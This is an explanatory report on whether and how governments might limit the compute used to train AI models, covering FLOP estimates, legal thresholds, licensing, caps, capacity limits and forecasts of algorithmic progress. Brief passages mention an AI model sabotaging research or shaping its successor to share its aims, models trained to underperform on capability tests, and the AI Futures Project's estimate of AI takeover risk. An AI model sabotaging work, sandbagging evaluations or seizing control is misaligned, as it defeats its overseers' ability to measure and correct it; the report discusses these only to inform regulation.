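# Will Governments Limit the Computing Power Used to Train AI?

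## What would count as a limit on AI training compute?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers produce them through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the parameters a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers have increased it steeply because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

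Governments have begun to write training compute into law, mostly to decide which developers must report to them or test their models. Some researchers want them to go further and forbid training runs above a certain size, to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. How likely governments are to limit training compute depends heavily on what counts as a limit. People say a law regulates compute whether it bans large training runs or allows them but requires companies to report them.

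### How to count training compute

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would correspond to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people in the field write them in shorthand, such as 1e25 for a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

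Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. For a language model the usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token the model first makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). A second pass then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six.

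For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper on manufacturing defects, gives the size of the Llama 3 training data as about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15 trillion is 3.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.8e25 FLOP, and another 0.6 trillion tokens would explain the difference.

Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Chips in a large cluster lose much of their time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI puts the share of peak speed that large runs achieve, called utilisation, at around 30 to 50%. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4e19 FLOP a day, so the run needs roughly 1.1 million chip-days. It would need 1.4 million at 30% and about 850,000 at 50%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*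 (2024) reports that Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation that many chips would finish the run in a little over two months.

For mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, the formula should count only the active parameters, those used for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Counting every parameter can put a model over a legal threshold. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the model Trinity Large at 1.3e24 FLOP, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion of its parameters gives 4.1e25 FLOP, well over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

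There is also no agreed rule about which work to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates cover only the final main training run. They leave out earlier test runs and post-training, the further training that improves or changes a model's abilities. The EU's act counts everything meant to make the model more capable before release, including generating artificial training data, so a company could honestly report two different totals for the same model depending on which method it used.

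### The known runs on one scale

The table lists the two best-known legal thresholds alongside the models. The model figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except GPT-2's, which comes from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The last column converts each total as if every run had used H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Reference point | FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
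| GPT-2 (2019) | 2e21 | 60 |
| Threshold in the EU AI Act | 1e25 | 290,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 610,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8e25 | 1.1 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4e25 | 1.9 million |
| Threshold in US Executive Order 14110 | 1e26 | 2.9 million |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6e26 | 13 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | 15 million |

Exact thresholds are hard to apply to rough estimates of training compute. Even in Epoch AI's most confident class of estimates, the true value may be three times higher or lower. In the least confident class, the factor is about 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of this class because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. GPT-4's training compute was probably above 1e25 FLOP, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

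The estimate for Grok 4 is hardly firmer. Its developer, xAI, has made only vague public statements, so Epoch AI relied on those and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours (about 10 million chip-days), cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Ten million chip-days is a third less than the table's conversion gives. For the published figures for compute and chip time to both be right, each chip must have run at about 57% of its 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. xAI may have done part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the figures may be somewhat off.

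In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026 (the year's most capable models, whose developers keep the parameters private). If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would use about 2.5e27 FLOP, but developers do not always follow this trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* names GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller models that Grok 4 did not clearly beat.

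Legal thresholds stay fixed until lawmakers change them. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and it projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

### Why regulators reach for compute

A government that fears dangerous abilities would rather regulate them directly, but, as Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. They know in advance how much compute they will use, because running tens of thousands of chips for months takes planning. A rule about compute therefore lets a government act before the model exists.

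The other attractions have to do with compute being physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties:

- It is detectable, since large runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable: a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
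- It is quantifiable.
- It comes through a supply chain that a few companies dominate.

Belfield compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A rule about the largest training runs would affect a handful of very rich companies but not universities or small firms.

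Quantifiability is the weakest of the four properties in practice. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Compute is also only a proxy for what regulators care about. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error quite smoothly, but practical abilities appear less predictably, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

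For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, and having a way to update it. This advice suits a reporting duty better than a ban, because a reporting threshold that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, while a ban with too low a threshold outlaws harmless models. A ban with too high a threshold leaves dangerous models legal.

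### Four kinds of rule

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may require anything from filing a form to stopping training. The mildest rules impose duties but let developers who meet them train a model of any size. The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as reporting and testing, as did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also imposed a duty based on hardware, requiring cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

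Under a licensing rule, training above the threshold is unlawful unless the government has approved it beforehand. Belfield sketches how duties could grow into such a rule. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. How much a licensing rule limits training depends on the regulator, who might approve every application within a week or none at all. In borderline cases, a rule is a duty if a developer who has done everything the law requires may start the run without waiting for anyone's consent, and otherwise a licensing rule.

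A ceiling can be a compute cap or a capacity limit. A compute cap is a legal maximum on the compute anyone may use in a single training run, such as 1e27 FLOP. A moratorium on runs over a given size is a compute cap with an end date. A capacity limit restricts how much computing hardware one owner or site may hold or run. Unlike a compute cap, it also constrains inference, the running of finished models.

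A capacity limit does not cap the total compute of a training run, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) counts the runs possible in one month. By November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% utilisation, with every chip on one run, it would pass 1e26 FLOP in two days and match Grok 4's training compute in ten. A site a tenth as large would take a little over three months to match Grok 4. A capacity limit would rule out runs of that size only if it were low enough to make them impractically slow.

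Indirect limits apply to the chips or data centres needed for training, without regulating training itself. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers can still train whatever their hardware allows, but the controls keep that hardware scarce. A pause on building data centres also limits future computing capacity, even where officials adopt it to hold down electricity prices or conserve water.

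### Three definitions of a limit

A narrow definition of a limit on training compute includes only ceilings, which are legal maximums on the amount of compute or hardware. A middle definition adds licensing, because a government that must give permission can refuse it. A broad definition also includes indirect limits. None of the three includes duties or a company's voluntary promise to limit its own training compute.

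| Kind of rule | Example | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Reporting and testing above 1e25 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Permission | Licence needed above a threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ceilings | Compute cap, capacity limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect limits | Chip export controls, pause on data-centre building | No | No | Yes |

The choice of definition can by itself determine a forecast. On the broad definition, governments have already limited training compute, since American export controls have limited the compute available in China for years. A forecaster using that definition could therefore put the chance that "governments limit training compute" at 100%, while another who agreed on every fact but had ceilings in mind could put it very low.

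### The vocabulary of forecasting

Some evidence on how likely a limit is comes from platforms such as Metaculus, where people publish probabilities for future events. A forecasting question specifies an event and a deadline, for example "Will the United States forbid training runs above 1e27 FLOP before 2030?" Its resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Here they would need to specify whether a law that allows such runs under licence counts as forbidding them. The community forecast combines the probabilities of everyone who has forecast the question.

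A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. If governments had banned 2 out of 20 comparable technologies (the numbers are invented), the base rate would be 10%. A forecaster could start from that figure and adjust it for how AI differs from those technologies.

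## Which domestic policies could restrict training compute?

A government acting alone can regulate training on its territory or by its own companies. The United States has unusual reach because five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. Its rules could target the size of a single training run, the hardware a company owns, how the company divides that hardware between research and serving customers, or what the finished model can do. Each target requires officials to measure something different, and much of the disagreement between the proposals is about which measurements officials could trust.

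### Licences and caps on single runs

Under a licensing law, a developer planning a training run above the threshold would first apply to a regulator, giving details of the compute, hardware and safety measures. The regulator could approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions. A company that started without permission would face fines or prosecution. Belfield sketches a scheme that ends with such a licence.

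A developer waiting for a licence would probably use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, and so lose mostly time. If 100,000 H100s stood idle instead, a month's wait would cost about $144 million, based on Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, which imply a cost of about $2 per H100-hour.

The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator is slow to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises on this point a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. A licensing law with a similar deadline would have the same weakness.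 If the law instead treated a missed deadline as a refusal, a staff shortage could make the licensing requirement effectively a ban.

Under a compute cap, developers don't apply for permission, and officials only have to establish how much compute went into a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has proposed combining a cap with an approval rule. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), MIRI would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP and get approval for them. MIRI designed the proposal for an international agreement, but one country could write the same limits into its own law.

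Those thresholds are very low by current standards. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. Ten H100s running for a month would reach the approval level, so the rule would cover many universities and start-ups. A cap of 1e27 FLOP would affect only a few rich companies and would still allow the largest publicly known run.

A cap also needs a definition of a single run. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, call the result a finished model, and start a new run from it. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover all the compute used to produce a model, including the compute used for any earlier model it started from.

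### Limits on hardware and construction

A capacity limit might forbid any owner to operate more than the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, whether or not the chips are being used to train a model. Lawmakers could set the limit as a number of chips, but a limit in FLOP/s would stay meaningful for longer because new chips are faster. Inspectors could check compliance using sales records, electricity use and a physical count.

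The drawback of capacity limits is that the same chips also serve customers. A low limit per owner would force the largest cloud companies to sell or switch off hardware, even if they used it only for inference. A limit per site would cost them less, since they could spread the hardware over more buildings, but they might then link the buildings and train one model across them. Perhaps for these reasons, few proposals for domestic regulation rely on capacity limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lists compute supply as a possible target but recommends other measures.

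A pause on data-centre construction is easier to enforce, because large sites are hard to hide and already need approval from planning authorities and electricity companies. The pause applies to all developers and builders, whatever they plan to run. Supporters may well see this breadth as an advantage, but it makes the pause a poor way to limit training runs. Existing sites also keep working, and their owners can install faster chips. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 alone could perform about 1.9e28 FLOP in a year, enough for 37 runs the size of Grok 4 or one far larger than any on record.

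In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a political backlash might produce. They want any intervention to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A general pause on construction would also restrict development that poses no such risk, and would slow the spread of existing AI.

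### Records that make the other rules enforceable

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A record-keeping rule would require cloud companies to check customers' identities, keep records of their chip use and report anyone who might be preparing a large training run. Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to draft such a rule for foreign customers.

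Such records show the most that a customer could have computed, but not what it did compute. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The chips would perform 2.6e25 FLOP at peak speed, or about 1e25 at 40% utilisation. The company may therefore have crossed the EU's threshold of 1e25, but it cannot have crossed 1e26. If it also rented 10,000 from each of four other providers, it could have crossed 1e26, and only an authority that collects records from all five would notice. The rule costs much less than a capacity limit, but it requires cloud companies to give the government commercial information, and it does not itself forbid any training.

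Customer checks do not help with a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that such companies log every job they run, recording the chip type, number of chip-hours, user, model and data involved. Each company would then sort the jobs into capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

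### Limits on research compute: the AI Futures Project's options

A government with reliable logs could restrict how a company uses its hardware without restricting the hardware itself. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The AI Futures Project has worked out this approach in the most detail. It proposes four measures for the US government and suggests starting with the simplest, but it calls the measures tentative because its staff spent less than a week on them.

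One option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies might generate data in advance to train on once the pause ended, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. The pause would also stop safety research that needs compute, and an exemption for it would be hard to police because safety and capabilities research overlap.

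The next measure would let some training resume. Each company would have to use a minimum share of its compute to serve outside customers, for example 70%, and another share for safety research that it publishes, for example 25%, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company might try to evade this limit by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data, so the Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the accounts.

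A 5% share of a company's computing power could still allow large training runs. If a company had only Colossus 2, its 5% would equal 75,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would pass 1e26 FLOP in 39 days and match Grok 4's training compute in a little over six months, provided the company did no other capabilities research. The allowance would also grow with every chip the company bought. Anyone writing a forecasting question would have to decide whether a maximum share counts as a limit on training compute.

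The Project proposes publishing the safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all the work and give the results to its competitors. But companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it only if the arrangement works.

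The Project's more basic doubt about fixed shares is that they cause most of their delay while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety work themselves.

As an alternative to the minimum shares, the government could restrict which models help with AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would not limit the size of training runs. Compared with the minimum shares, it would slow progress more at high capability levels and less at low ones. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. However, auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model counted as AI research, and exceptions for safety work could be abused. The Project admits that it has not examined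 this idea as closely as the others.

The most ambitious measure is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level. The Project's example limit is roughly 1% per company per month. It assumes three frontier companies and 18 months, at full speed, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Without regulation, that period would carry a 75% chance of AI taking over, which the Project thinks regulation could cut to around 40%.

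The arithmetic is roughly right. If three companies each run a 1% risk a month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. But the rule is meant to lengthen that period, and over 30 months the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The Project calls its 1% figure enormously high, comparing it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

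The Project's doubts about this measure mostly concern the assessors, who would have to produce accurate numbers for events that have never happened while companies pressed them for low ones. A hostile government could use their verdicts to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute rule that applies to everyone equally. The Project also worries that companies would focus on keeping short-term risk low and neglect long-term safety research.

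Competition with China also limits all four measures. The Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It concludes that a purely domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most. Its members agree that the United States should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether it should do so now.

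The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, prefers incentives to fixed shares. The government would define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safer activities, such as serving customers or developing applications. Fist and Khan are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

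### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier in a September 2026 essay. On 30 November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, describes the proposed law's five principles in detail.

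Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and before they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would also examine each model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block the model's training, internal use or release. In June Amodei had already asked for compulsory third-party testing and an agency with the power to block or withdraw models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

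Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. His September plan gave them desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable results. According to the newsletter thezvi, companies have not yet given evaluators all the access they promised, and a company could easily game its own risk reports.

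The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so each new generation would probably be delayed by less than the full 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's nine-month period is at least three times as long and covers every new model, not only those that are much more capable.

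Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as their developers intend) but not for capabilities research. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

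Anthropic has separately postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continue. CEO Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

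The fifth principle bears most directly on training compute. According to UA.News, Amodei considers two ways to slow frontier AI development. A law could limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels until their safety measures had improved to match. He prefers capability thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no specific values.

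Amodei's law would therefore not count as a limit on training compute under the narrow, middle or broad definition. A company that had met its duties could start a run of any size without permission, although a regulator could stop the run.

### Compute caps or capability thresholds?

Amodei's preference fits his general view that the risks of AI depend on how carefully companies build it. A capability threshold lets a company continue once its safeguards are good enough, so the company has a reason to invest in them. A compute cap treats careful and careless developers alike, and can even discourage safer methods. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use safer methods that are ten times less efficient. They would benefit from this under a risk limit, but under a compute cap they would reach the limit at a much lower level of capability, which would give them a strong reason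 to choose the more efficient and more dangerous method.

The main argument for compute caps is that officials can check a training run's planned compute before it starts, but can test capability only once a model exists. By the time evaluators discover a dangerous ability, staff may already be using the model, and somebody may steal it. Caps are also harder to manipulate, because an auditor can add up chip-hours, while the result of a capability test depends on which tasks the evaluators choose and whether the company has trained its model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this kind of cheating, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can do them.

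Better forecasts would narrow the gap. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The number comes directly from the model's loss, which is its average prediction error:

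perplexity = e^loss.

Loss falls quite smoothly as compute rises, so a developer can estimate the loss before starting a large run. A legal limit on predicted loss would work much like a compute cap adjusted for each developer's methods.

But loss is a poor measure of some of the abilities that regulators worry about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and main stage of training. Pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers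 also calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged, so a single legal limit would first require a common method.

A law could use a compute threshold to select which models evaluators examine and a capability threshold to determine what happens next. Amodei's June plan apparently took this form. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) summarises it as compulsory testing for models above a compute threshold. This combination is more precise than a cap and gives regulators early notice of large training runs. But regulators must still recognise danger in time and stop a company that has already spent a large sum, whereas a cap works even if they can do neither.

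### One planned run under four rules

Suppose a company owns 500,000 H100s and plans a training run of 1e27 FLOP, about twice the compute used for Grok 4. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 59 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $1.4 billion. The legal limits in the table are hypothetical.

| Rule | What the company may do | Time to reach 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed above 1e26 FLOP | Start once the regulator approves | 59 days plus the wait |
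| Compute cap of 5e26 FLOP | Train half as much | Not legally possible |
| Capacity limit of 100,000 H100s per owner | Train on a fifth of its chips | 293 days |
| Capability threshold | Start at once, subject to later tests | 59 days |

Under the licensing rule, if the regulator approves the run after 90 days, the company can train the model at full size but finishes three months late. If the regulator refuses, the company can still train a model with just under 1e26 FLOP without approval, which takes six days.

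Under the cap, the company has to redesign the model. Training compute is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the company could halve it by cutting both numbers by about 29%. The smaller run takes 29 days. The company could then use the second month to train another model of the same size, because the cap does not restrict its total compute.

The company could still carry out its original plan under the capacity limit, but the run would take almost ten months, and few companies would spend that long on one run while competitors released new models. If it kept to 59 days, it would reach 2e26 FLOP. Either way, it would have to get rid of 400,000 chips, including any it needed for serving customers. If the limit applied to each site instead, the company could keep all its chips by dividing them among five sites.

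Under the capability threshold, the company starts training on the planned date. Evaluators might test the model halfway through, after the company had spent about $700 million, and the regulator could stop the run if the results were alarming. If they tested only the finished model and found that it exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards, the regulator could forbid its release and internal use. The company would then have spent $1.4 billion on a model that it could not use but would still have to protect from theft.

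## Would a limit keep working as AI methods improve?

A fixed limit of 1e25 or 1e27 FLOP applies to more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. They also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a training run below the limit can later produce an ability that once required a run above it. The main problem for a reporting duty is the growing number of models, while the bigger problem for a cap is that a dangerous model needs less compute over time.

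### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they averaged the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data with a 3.4-fold forecast from the *AI 2027* project, giving the forecast three times as much weight. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

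To divide that compute among models of different sizes, they followed the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation a thousand times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the largest model's share of the year's training compute (5% to 50%). The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

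| Threshold | Models above it, end of 2026 | Models above it, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 1e26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 1e27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 falls inside the range. Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. That is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their medians are probably somewhat low, since the database includes only notable models, such as those with a high cost or many citations. But they count models from all countries, and no single government's rule would cover them all.

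Under a cap, developers could not train these models legally, so the forecast suggests how much a cap would prevent. A cap of 1e27 FLOP adopted at the end of 2026 would affect almost no existing models, but two years later it might be blocking more than two dozen. As the cap blocked more models each year, companies would probably press harder for governments to raise it.

A reporting threshold could instead move with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run, with little change between 2025 and 2028, so regulators' workload would stay about the same. If a cap rose in the same way, it would not stop training runs from growing.

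The EU can change its threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for updating it automatically. He also cites a recommendation to raise it to 1e26 FLOP and review it regularly. The increase would spare many developers the paperwork, but if methods keep improving, models below the new threshold could eventually be as capable as the ones regulators worry about today.

### How fast do methods improve?

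Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express it as a factor per year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), at a factor of 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

That factor comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on the pretraining of language models between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and stresses how uncertain they all are. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) quickly become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models.

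Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the benchmark problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability, and more on an easier one. They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k shows how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement. The main result is a factor of about 6 a year, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50. However, k had to be estimated from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, and the result is very sensitive to k.

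The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for MIRI. Scher took a series of scores on an index combining ten benchmarks, found the least compute any model had used to reach each score, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60, but individual results ranged from 2 to 30,000.

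A critic replied that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because they used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and partly because newer models often use more compute to answer each question. Although they disagreed about the method, they largely agreed that 3 was too low. When both predicted how far the compute needed to match one efficient Chinese model would fall in a year, Scher said 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

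Some estimates are lower. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, but a compute cap would not restrict either.

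### How long would a cap last?

If a capability needs C FLOP today, the cap is L and the yearly factor is g, the capability will fit under the cap after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(g) years.

Suppose a capability needs 5e26 FLOP, roughly the training compute of Grok 4. C / L is then 50 under a cap of 1e25 FLOP and 500 under MIRI's proposed cap of 1e24 FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | Years until it fits under 1e25 | Years until it fits under 1e24 |
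|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A cap ten times stricter gains about two years at a factor of 3, and less than seven months at a factor of 60.

More developers could also afford the run by then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At a factor of 3, a run matching Grok 4 would cost about $4 million instead of $490 million by the time it fitted under the 1e25 cap.

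One reason a cap might last longer than the table suggests is that the higher estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that some model already has. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If a cap had stopped everyone from training the stronger model, there would be nothing to distil. The table is therefore a better guide to abilities that exist today than to abilities that would first require a training run above the cap.

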